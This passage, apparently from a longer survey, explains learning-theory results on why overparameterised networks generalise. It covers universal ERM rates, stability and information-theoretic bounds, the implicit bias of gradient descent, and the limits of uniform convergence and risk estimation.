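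In *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, Hanneke and Xu (2024) determined how fast the error of the worst ERM rule falls on realisable distributions. If ERM learns a class, its worst rate is e^(−n), 1/n, (log n)/n or arbitrarily slow. The rate is exponential only for finite classes and arbitrarily slow exactly when the VC dimension is infinite. For the remaining classes, a more technical property determines whether it is 1/n or (log n)/n.

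| Class | VC dimension | Best learner | Worst ERM rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any finite class of at least three functions | Finite | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Limits on the whole numbers | 1 | e^(−n) | 1/n |
| Single whole numbers ("yes" at one number only) | 1 | e^(−n) | (log n)/n |
| Limits on the real line | 1 | 1/n | 1/n |
| Half-planes | 3 | 1/n | (log n)/n |
| Villages | Infinite | e^(−n) | Arbitrarily slow |

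The class of single whole numbers shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose that k numbers are equally likely and all have the label "no". Every function in the class answers "yes" on some number, and the worst ERM rule picks a function that answers "yes" on one of the k numbers it has not yet seen. It takes about k ln k draws to see them all, and until then the risk stays at 1/k. A learner that answers "no" everywhere until it sees a "yes" avoids these errors, but it is not an ERM rule because "always no" is not in the class.

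### Noisy labels

All these rates assume that the class contains nearly perfect functions. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, dropped this assumption and studied excess risk, which is the learner's risk minus the lowest risk in the class. The worst ERM rule then has a rate of e^(−n) for finite classes and o(n^(−1/2)) for infinite classes of finite VC dimension, while for classes of infinite VC dimension its rate is arbitrarily slow or worse. Here o(n^(−1/2)) means that the excess risk times the square root of n goes to zero on every distribution.

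Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, found the best rates for any learner. Finite classes have the rate e^(−n), and the same two trees as before sort the infinite classes:

- Without an infinite Littlestone tree, the rate is e^(−o(n)). A learner can come as close to exponential as one specifies in advance, but not reach it on every distribution.
- With an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, the rate is o(n^(−1/2)).
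- With an infinite VCL tree, the rate is arbitrarily slow.

For many familiar classes, including half-planes, the improvement over PAC theory is slight. The distribution-free rate for excess risk is n^(−1/2), and the universal rate is guaranteed to be faster only by a factor that may grow extremely slowly.

### What an unknown constant leaves open

Universal learning removes one objection to PAC theory, since it allows the same learner to do well on true labels and badly on random ones. But it does not predict which will happen on a given sample. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, each with three colour values from 0 to 255, so there are about 10^7,398 possible images. The class of all yes-or-no labellings of these images is therefore finite, and hence learnable at an exponential rate, even if each image has a fixed random label. The difference between true and random labels appears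 only in the constants, which depend on the unknown data distribution.

Hanneke and Xu derived distribution-independent constants in the ERM rates for some classes. These constants are valid only asymptotically, so they do not give a practitioner an error guarantee for a training set of, say, 50,000 images.

### Bounds that adapt to the sample

Practitioners would rather have a bound they can compute from their data. **Structural risk minimisation**, developed by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, partly meets this need. The theorist arranges classes in a sequence from simple to rich before seeing the data. The learner then minimises the sum of the empirical risk and a penalty that grows with the richness of the class.

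A union bound shows how this works when some rule fits the sample perfectly. Suppose that the kth class contains 100^k rules, and allot it a share δ/(k(k + 1)) of the permitted probability of failure. The shares add up to δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the kth class that fits all m examples then has a risk of at most

(k ln 100 + ln(k(k + 1)/δ)) / m.

With 1,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence, a perfect fit from the third class has a risk of at most 2.1 per cent, and one from the sixth class at most 3.6 per cent. The learner does not have to know in advance which class it will need. The sample size for a given accuracy now depends on the true rule, but still not on the distribution of inputs. Benedek and Itai called this *nonuniform learning*, and Bousquet and colleagues credit them with a 1994 theorem that it is possible exactly when the class is a countable union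 of classes of finite VC dimension.

The usual penalties are distribution-free upper bounds on the generalisation gap within each class, and *Model Selection and Error Estimation* notes that they may be too conservative for a specific distribution. In *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, Koltchinskii proposed computing the penalty from the sample, using the Rademacher complexity of the class. This penalty improves on the usual ones when the inputs make the class effectively small, but not for the networks in the random-label experiments.

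Structural risk minimisation also fixes the order of the rules before the data arrive. In 1998 John Shawe-Taylor, Peter Bartlett, Robert Williamson and Martin Anthony introduced the **luckiness** framework, in which the order depends on the sample. A luckiness function scores how well a rule suits the sample, and luckier rules count as simpler. The standard example is the *margin* of a linear rule, the distance from its boundary to the nearest training point. The same rule may have a wide margin on one sample and a narrow one on another, so rules cannot be ranked by margin before the data arrive.

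Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini (1998), in *Data-Dependent Structural Risk Minimisation for Perceptron Decision Trees*, quote the resulting theorem. If a linear rule labels m examples correctly with margin γ, then with probability at least 1 − δ its risk is at most

(2/m) (k log(8em/k) log(32m) + log(8m/δ)).

Here k replaces the VC dimension. It is roughly the largest number of points that linear rules can label in every possible way while keeping each point at least γ/8 from the boundary. For inputs within a ball of radius R, k is at most 576R²/γ² + 1 regardless of the number of coordinates, whereas the VC dimension of linear rules grows with that number.

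The bound is still very loose. When both labels occur in the sample, the margin cannot exceed R. Even at that maximum, k can reach 577 for inputs with many coordinates, and with 50,000 examples the bound is above 100 per cent. Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini also stress that nothing guarantees a wide margin in advance. Before seeing the sample, one can rely only on the VC bound, and the margin bound improves on it only if the distribution is favourable.

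They tested whether margins matter in practice on decision trees that use a linear rule at each branching. They grew a tree with a standard program, then replaced each linear rule with the widest-margin rule that split the training examples the same way, so both trees labelled the training sample identically. The wide-margin tree was more accurate on new data in all four data sets, by 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points. The test sets were small, however. One had 60 irises, and the wide-margin tree classified only one more of them correctly.

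In that experiment, a separate step in the program widened the margins. Gradient descent on a neural network has no such step, and the theorem applies to a wide-margin rule without explaining why training would find one. Any tendency to find wide-margin rules has to come from the training algorithm.

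## What changes if the training algorithm is fixed?

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) point out in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* that many different learning rules can count as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), so ERM is not a complete algorithm. Theorists can ignore the differences between these rules in PAC theory, but the differences matter for an overparameterised network, so there they study the specific procedure used to choose the predictor.

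### Gradient descent picks the smallest solution

Gradient descent is SGD with the whole sample as its batch. Each step moves in the direction that most quickly reduces the *loss*, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. Suppose a linear model with two weights must fit one example, with input (1, 2) and label 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits it perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2).

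If the loss is ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², its gradient is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) times the input (1, 2), so weights that start at (0, 0) always move along the direction (1, 2). With a step size of 0.1, each step halves the remaining error, and the weights move to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), and converge to (1, 2). The squares of the weights at (1, 2) add up to 5, less than for any other solution. The sum is 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0).

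The same thing happens whenever a linear model has more weights than examples and can fit them all. Gradient descent on squared error, started from zero with small enough steps, converges to the perfect fit with the smallest norm (length). Each example contributes a multiple of its own input to the gradient, so the weights are always a weighted sum of the training inputs, and so is the perfect fit w they converge to. Any other perfect fit can be written w + v, where v changes none of the training predictions and so is perpendicular to every training input, and therefore to w. By Pythagoras, ‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖², which is larger than ‖w‖².

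This preference is an *implicit* bias, since nobody added a penalty on large weights. It depends on choices unrelated to the example, such as the starting point, the update rule and the units. Starting from (4, 0), gradient descent ends at (4.2, 0.4). Starting from zero, a method that uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate moves both weights equally and, with tiny steps, ends near (1.67, 1.67). If we record the second input in units a tenth as large, its value becomes 20, and gradient descent from zero relies on it almost entirely. The smallest solution predicts well only if the true rule is also small in the chosen coordinates.

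### Gradient descent widens the margin

The luckiness theorem gave a better bound for linear rules with wide margins but did not explain why training would find one. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) explained this for linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the model's output multiplied by the label, +1 or −1. A correct prediction has positive u, and the loss falls as u grows. If some linear rule classifies the whole sample correctly, no finite weights minimise the loss, because doubling that rule's weights always reduces the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit during training, but only their direction affects the predicted labels.

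Soudry and colleagues proved that for any linearly separable sample, any starting point and any small enough fixed step size, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example u ≥ 1, and ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t. The direction of ŵ is the one with the widest margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* compares its role to that of the smallest-norm solution in regression.

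This happens because examples contribute unequally to the gradient. Once u is large, an example contributes in proportion to e^(−u), so one with u = 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with u = 20. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary dominate every step. The direction of the weights then approaches a sum of those examples with non-negative coefficients, which is the condition for the widest margin.

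Convergence to the widest-margin direction is very slow. After t steps, the loss falls like 1/t, but the distance from that direction usually falls only like 1/log t. Between a thousand steps and a million, the loss drops about a thousandfold and the distance only by half. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence is why training past a perfect fit can still help. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, a network's error on held-out images fell from 12.4 per cent after 50 passes through the data to 8.9 per cent after 4,000. But most of that gain came before the training error reached zero. After the 400th pass, when the network still misclassified 0.07 per cent of the training images, held-out error improved by only 0.2 points.

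The bias depends on the training algorithm. Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight, did not converge to the widest-margin rule on one of Soudry and colleagues' small data sets. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) credits Lyu and Li with extending the widest-margin result in 2020 to deep homogeneous networks, where multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. But Soudry and colleagues caution that a small norm in a network's parameters does not generally translate into a known property of the function it computes. Experimenters also disagree about how much of the useful bias comes from the optimiser and how much from the architecture.

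These theorems identify the solution that gradient descent reaches but do not bound its risk. If random labels are linearly separable, gradient descent finds the widest margin for them too, and that margin may be tiny.

### Stability and the generalisation gap

In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) bounded the gap without identifying the solution, by measuring how much a learner's output depends on any single example. A learner has **uniform stability** ε if replacing any one example in any sample changes its predictor's loss on any input-label pair by at most ε. If the learner is random, the change is averaged over its randomness. Their definition removes an example instead of replacing it, which changes ε by at most a factor of two.

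We can use stability to bound the expected gap with a short argument. Suppose we train the learner on n men and draw one more from the same population.

1. Pick a man from the sample. Averaged over samples, the predictor's loss on him is the expected empirical risk.
2. The predictor's average loss on the extra man is the expected risk, because he played no part in training.
3. Now swap the two men and retrain. Both come from the same distribution, so the new predictor's average loss on the extra man, who is now in the sample, is again the expected empirical risk.
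4. The expected gap is therefore the average difference between two losses on the same man, from predictors whose samples differ in one example. By stability, this is at most ε.

Neither the VC dimension nor the number of parameters enters the argument. Bousquet and Elisseeff also proved a version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For losses between 0 and 1, it bounds the risk by

empirical risk + ε + (2nε + 1) √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

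If ε is 1/n and there are 50,000 examples, the bound limits the gap to about 2 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence. The bound is useful only if ε shrinks faster than 1/√n.

Many methods that penalise large weights meet this condition, with ε proportional to 1/(λn), where λ is the strength of the penalty. Plain ERM often does not, and Bousquet and Elisseeff warn that their method does not suit it. The clerk's mislabelled records show why interpolation is a problem. A learner that fits them perfectly has a gap of at least 10 percentage points, so its ε for the error rate cannot fall below 0.1, however many men it sees. (For a deterministic classifier judged by right or wrong answers, ε can only be 0 or 1, so stability analyses usually use a smoother loss.)

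### How stable is stochastic gradient descent?

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, computed a stability constant for SGD. They compared two runs that start from the same weights and visit examples in the same random order, on samples that differ in one example. For a loss that is convex in the weights (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), they assumed that the slope never exceeds L and changes at a rate of at most β.

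At most steps both runs use the same example. With a step size of at most 2/β, such a step cannot push the two sets of weights further apart. With probability 1/n a step uses the example that differs, and the distance between the runs then grows by at most 2L times the step size. Adding up the expected growth over T steps and multiplying by L gives

ε ≤ (2L²/n) × (the sum of the T step sizes).

The bound doubles if we double every step size or, with constant steps, train for twice as long. Longer training also lowers the empirical risk, so the best guarantee on risk comes from stopping when further training would raise the bound by more than it lowers the empirical risk. If the loss curves upwards by at least γ in every direction, the runs keep contracting towards each other, and ε is at most 2L²/(γn) for any training time.

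Neural networks have non-convex losses, on which even a shared example can drive the runs apart. Hardt and colleagues handled this with step sizes that shrink at least as fast as c/t, where t counts the steps. The two runs are identical until they first meet the differing example, and by then the steps are usually small. For losses between 0 and 1, the resulting bound grows with T in proportion to

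T^(βc/(βc + 1)) / n.

The bound depends heavily on the exponent. Suppose there are 50,000 examples, each step uses one, and the remaining constant, 2cL², is 1. If βc = 1, the bound is 0.9 percentage points after one pass and 8.9 after a hundred. If βc = 10, it is 41 points after one pass and becomes vacuous before the end of the third. The required step sizes are also restrictive, since the network of Soudry and colleagues was trained with a constant step size for thousands of passes. Its held-out error kept falling, whereas a bound of this kind can only rise with training time.

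The analysis does explain why common practices such as weight decay and dropout might help. Both lower the bound, weight decay by reducing the effective β and dropout by reducing the effective L. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) addresses the same question for momentum, a common variant of SGD that carries part of each step into the next.

### Learning without uniform convergence

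Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found that a stable algorithm can learn some problems for which uniform convergence fails. They worked in a setting due to Vapnik that includes classification as a special case. In this setting, a learner chooses any object h, such as a vector, and incurs a loss that depends on h and a random example.

A version of their main example involves a survey with infinitely many questions, of which each respondent answers a random half. The learner must estimate the vector of typical answers, and its loss is the distance between its estimate and a respondent's answers on the questions he answered. Suppose everyone's true answer to every question is zero. In any finite sample, some question was answered by nobody. An estimate of 1 for that question and 0 for the rest fits the sample perfectly, but half of all new respondents will answer that question, so the estimate's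 risk is ½. The all-zero estimate has zero risk. ERM can therefore fail at every sample size, and a slightly altered loss makes it fail even though the minimiser is unique.

The problem is still learnable, by minimising the average loss plus a penalty, (λ/2)‖h‖². The penalty makes the objective curve upwards in every direction, so replacing one of n examples changes the loss at any point by at most about 4L²/(λn), where L bounds the slope of the loss. If λ shrinks like 1/√n, both this change and the distortion from the penalty go to zero. The method works on every distribution, in any number of dimensions, for any convex loss of bounded slope on a bounded set. Uniform convergence still fails, so it cannot explain why the problem is learnable.

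Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then proved that a problem in this setting is learnable exactly when some stable learner's empirical risk approaches the lowest possible as the sample grows. Here stability means that replacing one training example changes the loss only slightly, averaged over which example is replaced.

The theorem explains less about practical algorithms than it may seem to. Part of the proof makes a successful learner stable by training it on only about √n of the n examples, so that replacing any of the others doesn't change its output. The theorem also uses a distribution-free definition of learnability, and the link with stability can fail for a single distribution. For example, suppose each hypothesis h is a finite set of numbers, with a loss of 0 on numbers in the set and 1 on all others. If the numbers come from a continuous distribution, every h has risk 1, so ERM is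 as good as any learner. But ERM can choose the set of all the sampled numbers, which has an empirical risk of 0, so the gap between its risk and its empirical risk is as large as possible.

### True and random labels get the same bound

Uniform stability explains deep learning poorly because its constant must hold for every possible sample, including samples with random labels, and so cannot depend on whether the labels are real. Zhang and colleagues raised this objection alongside their random-label experiments, in which a small Inception network had a generalization gap of about 90 points. A valid stability constant for that training procedure must therefore be at least about 0.9. The same constant applies to the true labels, where the gap was 14 points.

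The theorem of Hardt and colleagues is consistent with this. When its bound is small, SGD cannot fit random labels, because doing so would produce a large gap between training and test error. Zhang and colleagues' networks did fit random labels, so a uniform stability bound cannot be informative for training that long.

We can make stability depend on the labels by averaging over samples from the actual distribution instead of taking the worst case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that if we average everything, the average change in loss on the replaced example equals the expected gap, as the four-step argument above suggests. Stability in this sense is therefore only another name for the quantity we wanted to explain, but it becomes useful when we can bound it in some other way.

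The one-nearest-neighbour rule offers such a route. Removing one man from a sample of n can change the prediction for a new man only if the removed man was the closest, which has probability 1/n by symmetry. The rule fits its training data exactly, so its training error is uninformative, but we can use its *leave-one-out error*, which tests each man on a predictor trained without him. Given this average stability, Bousquet and Elisseeff's results imply that, with 50,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence, the rule's risk exceeds its leave-one-out error by at most about 10 percentage points.

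In 2018, Ilja Kuzborskij and Christoph Lampert derived data-dependent stability bounds for SGD that involve the risk at the starting point and, for non-convex losses, the curvature there. The starting risk alone cannot distinguish true labels from random ones, since an untrained network usually predicts at chance level in both cases.

### What a predictor reveals about its sample

Information theory offers another measure that depends on both the distribution and the algorithm. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bounds*, describe this approach as treating a learning algorithm as a communication channel from the training data to the chosen predictor. The *mutual information* I(S; W) is the average amount by which knowing the learned weights W reduces uncertainty about the sample S. Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky proved in 2017 that for losses between 0 and 1, the expected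 gap is at most

√(I(S; W)/(2n)).

The output of a learner that ignores its training data contains no information about that data, and the expected gap between its training and test error is zero. If a learner chooses from a million functions, its output can contain at most ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats, of information about the data, which limits the expected gap to about 1.2 percentage points with 50,000 examples.

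For gradient descent, the bound can be infinite. In the two-weight example, training on a label y gives final weights of (y/5, 2y/5), which determine y exactly. If y can be any real number, the weights carry infinite information about it, no matter how well they predict.

Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou avoided this problem in 2020 with a *conditional* version. It draws 2n examples in n pairs and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training sample. It then measures how much information the weights contain about the coin tosses, given all 2n examples. *On Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information For Generalization* (Rammal, Achille and colleagues, 2022) states the resulting bound on the expected gap as √(2I/n), where I is this conditional information. I is at most n ln 2, or about 0.69n.

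This quantity does depend on the labels. Suppose a network fits all its training images and, like the small Inception, misclassifies 14.25 per cent of new ones. Whenever it misclassifies one image in a pair, an observer knows that the other was in the training sample. The information is therefore at least 0.1425 × n ln 2, so the bound is at least 44 points, about three times the true gap. With random labels, the same calculation gives a bound above 100 points. The bound can therefore differ between the two cases, but in this form it is far from tight.

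It also requires a lot of computation, because there are 2^n possible sequences of coin tosses. Rammal and colleagues instead remove one random example and measure how well one can tell from the weights which one is missing, so there are only n cases to consider. They report non-vacuous bounds for large networks fine-tuned on standard image-classification tasks.

In 2023 Mahdi Haghifam and colleagues studied convex problems for which the best possible error rate of gradient descent is known. They proved that neither the original nor the conditional bound can establish that rate, even when the analyst adds Gaussian noise to the final weights to hide some of the information.

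### Algorithmic luckiness

The information bounds average over samples, so they do not get tighter when the learner draws an easy one. Herbrich and Williamson's *Algorithmic Luckiness* derives a bound that does get tighter on easy samples. The original luckiness framework had to control every function at least as lucky as the chosen one, including functions the algorithm would never output. The new bound counts only functions that the algorithm can learn from reshuffled data.

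An *algorithmic luckiness* is any function that assigns a number to an algorithm and a sample. To analyse it, imagine a second sample of the same size n. Shuffle all 2n examples, train on the first n, and keep the learned function if the luckiness is no lower than before. Repeat this for every possible shuffle. The bound depends on how many different patterns of errors the resulting functions make on the 2n examples. Suppose that, with high enough probability, this number is at most 2^d, where d can be computed from the luckiness of the real sample. Then a predictor with no training errors has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a risk of at most

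(2/n)(d + log₂(4/δ)).

The second sample is only a device for the proof, and the learner never needs to collect it.

One application is to algorithms whose predictor depends on only a few training examples. An example is the learner that outputs the smallest rectangle around the men of medium build, since the lightest, heaviest, shortest and tallest of them determine the rectangle. If k examples are enough to reconstruct a predictor, then d is at most k log₂(2en/k), because there are at most (2en/k)^k ways to choose k examples from 2n. With 10,000 training examples, of which 100 determine a perfectly fitting classifier, the bound on its error is 18 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. If the same algorithm is given a sample with labels so irregular that the classifier needs 5,000 of the examples, the bound is vacuous.

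Herbrich and Williamson also applied the method to the widest-margin linear classifier. Their bound improves when the margin is wide, when the classifier is close to a combination of a few training inputs, and when the inputs form tight clusters. The proof works for any algorithm whose solution is a linear combination of the training inputs. To apply the method to a deep network, a theorist would still have to find a luckiness function that can be computed from the sample and limits what the network could have learned from the reshuffled data.

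## Can a guarantee be tight without naming both the data and the algorithm?

After the random-label experiments, theorists looked for bounds that assumed nothing about the data distribution or the training algorithm but depended on quantities they could measure on the trained network. Many of these bounds combined the sizes of the weights with the margins on the training examples.

### Norm and margin bounds

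In 2017 Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky extended margin bounds from linear rules to deep networks. A network gives each class a score, and its margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The *spectral norm* of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLUs never increase the distance between two vectors, so the product of the layers' spectral norms limits how quickly the scores can change with the input. An example whose margin is large relative to this product must lie far from the decision boundary, as with a wide-margin linear rule.

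Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, state the bound without its constants and logarithms. The risk is at most the fraction of training examples with a margin of γ or less, plus

(B / (γ√n)) × (product of the spectral norms) × (movement of the weights).

B is an upper limit on the length of the inputs, and the last factor measures how far each layer's weights moved from their random starting values, relative to the layer's spectral norm. Apart from the omitted logarithms, the bound does not depend directly on the number of parameters.

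Such bounds did badly in tests. In 2020 Yiding Jiang and colleagues examined more than a dozen of them and found almost all vacuous on the deep learning tasks of the time. They concluded that the proof of a vacuous bound is no evidence that the quantity in it causes good generalisation. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues reached similar findings in the same year with other measures of correlation, according to Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*

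### Bounds that grow with more data

A loose bound might still rise and fall with the true error. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore listed what a bound should do besides being small. It should change with width and depth as the generalization gap does, apply to the network that SGD actually produced, and rise when more labels are random. They knew of no bound that met all these requirements. They also added a requirement that the bound shrink with more data at the same rate as the error, which theorists had largely overlooked.

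To test this, they trained fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST samples of different sizes. They used SGD with one example per step and stopped when the network classified 99 per cent of the training examples with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), but the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n. Even after division by √n, the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would reduce the test error by nearly two-thirds but make the bounds almost five times as large.

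A parameter-counting bound may be loose, but it shrinks like 1/√n, so on this criterion the newer bounds were worse than the ones they replaced. Raising γ did not help. Measuring distance from some better centre than the starting weights did not seem promising either, because networks trained from the same start on two separate samples also ended up further apart as the samples grew. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the growth is not universal.

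### A linear classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence, on which all these bounds rely. They constructed a learning problem in which uniform convergence fails even when restricted to the functions that the algorithm actually learns from the given distribution.

In the simplest version, each input has one signal coordinate and D noise coordinates. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal is 2y/√n, and each noise coordinate is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance 32/D. The learner is a linear classifier whose weights start at zero. It takes one gradient step, which adds y times the input to the weights for every training example.

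The signal contributions all have the same sign, so they add up to a signal weight of n × 2/√n, or 2√n. The noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. With 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates, we can test what the classifier has learned by multiplying its output by the correct label. A positive result means the classifier answered correctly.

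| Input | Signal part | Noise part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | About 4 |
| Training example | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | About 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | About −28 |

A new example's noise is almost perpendicular to the noise weights, so the signal determines the prediction, and the classifier mislabels fewer than one new example in 20,000. A training example's noise matches its own contribution to the weights, which adds a term of about 32, the squared length of its noise vector, in favor of the correct label. If we reverse the noise and keep the signal and the label, this term changes sign and outweighs the signal, so the classifier mislabels every example in the noise-reversed sample.

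The reversed sample is as likely as the original because the Gaussian is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound may ignore a small fraction of unlucky samples, but it must ignore the same ones for every predictor. Suppose it ignores samples with a total probability of one quarter. A sample and its reversal then both remain with probability at least one half. In at least one of these pairs, the original sample produces a classifier that has a risk close to zero but gets the entire reversed sample wrong. The bound must cover this classifier on the reversed sample, so it must be close to 100 per cent. Nagarajan and Kolter proved this for any choice of ignored samples with a total probability of at most one quarter.

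This result goes further than the random-label experiments, which left open whether uniform convergence would work on a class suited to the data and the algorithm. Here every function in the class has a tiny risk, yet the bound is still nearly vacuous. This does not contradict the fundamental theorem because, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, uniform convergence can be necessary for learning a class on every distribution and still fail to explain one algorithm on one distribution.

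Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge a gap in this argument. Uniform convergence fails here on samples where a classifier with low risk has high empirical risk, but a user only needs a guarantee that the risk is not far above the empirical risk. Every classifier in the class has a tiny risk, so this one-sided version of uniform convergence holds trivially. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing techniques bound both sides and are hard to make one-sided. Even PAC-Bayesian bounds, which usually appear in one-sided form, are nearly vacuous in these examples. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with an explicit regulariser such as weight decay.

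### The same failure in a trained network

The noise coordinates in the linear example were added to produce the effect, so Nagarajan and Kolter looked for the same effect in an ordinary network. Their data came from two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and each point was labeled by the sphere it was on. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on n points, with n ranging from about 4,000 to 65,000. The test error fell roughly as 1/√n.

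They then moved each training point straight to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The resulting sample is correctly labelled and as likely as the original. The network misclassified every point in it, even when there were 60,000. Plots showed that this happens because the decision boundary bulges around a training point far enough to take in the nearest part of the other sphere. Around a random new point, the boundary usually runs between the spheres.

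Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds functions like this, which are simple on a large scale and have many small irregularities near the training data. The large-scale shape determines nearly all predictions on new inputs, but a uniform convergence bound also has to account for the irregularities. The experiment supports this conjecture for one simple task with a known symmetry. Nobody has an equally convenient way to turn a set of photographs into another, equally likely set on which a network fails.

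### Uniform convergence for a substitute predictor

In the linear example, one could set the noise weights to zero and get a good bound for the simpler classifier that remains. Nagarajan and Kolter regard this as an incomplete explanation, because the bound says nothing about the original. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, set out a way to connect the two. They choose a substitute predictor Q, which they call a surrogate, and split the expected gap of the original predictor h into three parts:

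- the risk of h minus the risk of Q;
- the generalisation gap of Q;
- the empirical risk of Q minus the empirical risk of h.

The three parts always add up to the gap of h. Uniform convergence only has to control the gap of Q, and the analyst bounds the other two differences by other means.

The main example is similar to the sphere experiment but simpler. The inputs are random strings of bits, and the correct label depends on whether at most half the bits are ones. An artificial learner labels every string correctly except those made by flipping every bit of a training string (unless they are in the sample too). It therefore has no training errors and almost no risk. But the flipped strings form a sample as likely as the original, and the learner mislabels all of them, so uniform convergence fails as before.

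The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training string and redraws them at random each time it makes a prediction. Its average risk is the same as the original learner's. It gets the opposite of a training string wrong only if the redrawn bits match the discarded ones, which has probability 2^(−k), or if that opposite is also the opposite of another training string after its bits are redrawn. For 1,000 training strings of 100 bits, discarding 20 bits lowers the bound on the original learner's expected gap to about 1.4 percentage points, and discarding 30 makes the bound negligible.

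Negrea and colleagues also treat linear regression with more weights than examples, in which the smallest perfect fit reproduces the noise in the training labels. Their surrogate is the fit the same method would find if the labels had no noise. Under certain conditions on the inputs, uniform convergence holds for these surrogates, although it fails for the original fits. The surrogate's squared error on the noisy training labels and the lowest risk any predictor can have are both about equal to the variance of the noise. The harm done by fitting the noise still needs a separate argument.

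The choice of surrogate determines whether the split explains anything. If Q ignores the sample, uniform convergence holds trivially because the class has only one member, and the calculation merely restates the gap. If Q is the original predictor, the split changes nothing. Negrea and colleagues point out both tautologies and look for useful surrogates in between. They find them in problems whose distributions they know completely, and the noise-free fit requires labels that no practitioner has. The method shows that uniform convergence can be part of an explanation, but it does not give a bound that one could compute for a trained image classifier.

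### Estimating risk from the sample and the predictor

These results concern only one method of proof, so another method might give a tight bound. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) asked whether any formula could be tight if it used only the training sample, the trained predictor and the hypothesis class.

Gastpar and colleagues call a class **estimable** from n examples, with accuracy ε and confidence 1 − δ, if there is a single function E of the predictor and the sample that, for every learning algorithm and every realisable distribution, is within ε of the predictor's risk with probability at least 1 − δ. A tight upper bound on risk is an estimate of this kind, and adding ε to such an estimate gives a tight upper bound. The definition excludes validation sets because they use additional data. Gastpar and colleagues also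 argue that a validation set measures success after the event, whereas a good bound should predict it and help people design better learners.

They prove that a class of large VC dimension d is not estimable from n ≤ d/2 examples with an accuracy better than about (d − n)/(4d). This limit is 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points, when n = d/2.

To see why, consider two algorithms in the setting of the no-free-lunch proof, where the class shatters d equally likely inputs and their true labelling is random. One algorithm happens to favour the true labelling and outputs it whenever it fits the sample, so its risk is zero. The other picks at random among all the labellings that fit. As in the proof, it mislabels about half of the unseen inputs, of which there are at least d − n, so its risk is about (d − n)/(2d) or more.

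Someone who sees only the sample and the predictor cannot tell these cases apart. In both, the predictor is a random labelling that fits the sample, and each combination of sample and predictor has the same probability under either algorithm. The estimate therefore has the same distribution in both cases, while the true risks differ by at least about (d − n)/(2d), so in at least one case the estimate must often be wrong by half that amount. Gastpar and colleagues show that this happens about half the time, so the bound's failures are not limited to a few pathological distributions.

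The condition n ≤ d/2 is easy to meet. Zhang and colleagues' construction gives a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 203,072 weights that can label any 100,000 distinct CIFAR-sized photographs in every possible way, so its class is not estimable from 50,000 training examples.

A bound that is valid for every algorithm and distribution must hold even when the learned rule generalizes badly, so it has to be loose when the rule generalizes well. Gastpar and colleagues illustrate this with margins. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, a linear rule determines the labels, and the algorithm favours that rule. The learned rule is perfect, but some training points lie very close to its boundary, so a margin bound on the generalization gap is large. They argue that the same limitation applies to VC bounds, Rademacher bounds, norm bounds and several measures of how flat the loss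 is around the learned weights, though they accept that others may classify some of these bounds differently.

### When the algorithm is known too

The argument relied on not knowing which algorithm produced the predictor, and knowing the algorithm can make estimation easy. If an algorithm outputs the same function whatever the data, that function's empirical risk is an excellent estimate of its risk, by the law of large numbers. Gastpar and colleagues therefore let the estimate depend on a complete description of the algorithm, and found that estimation is again difficult for algorithms that learn well.

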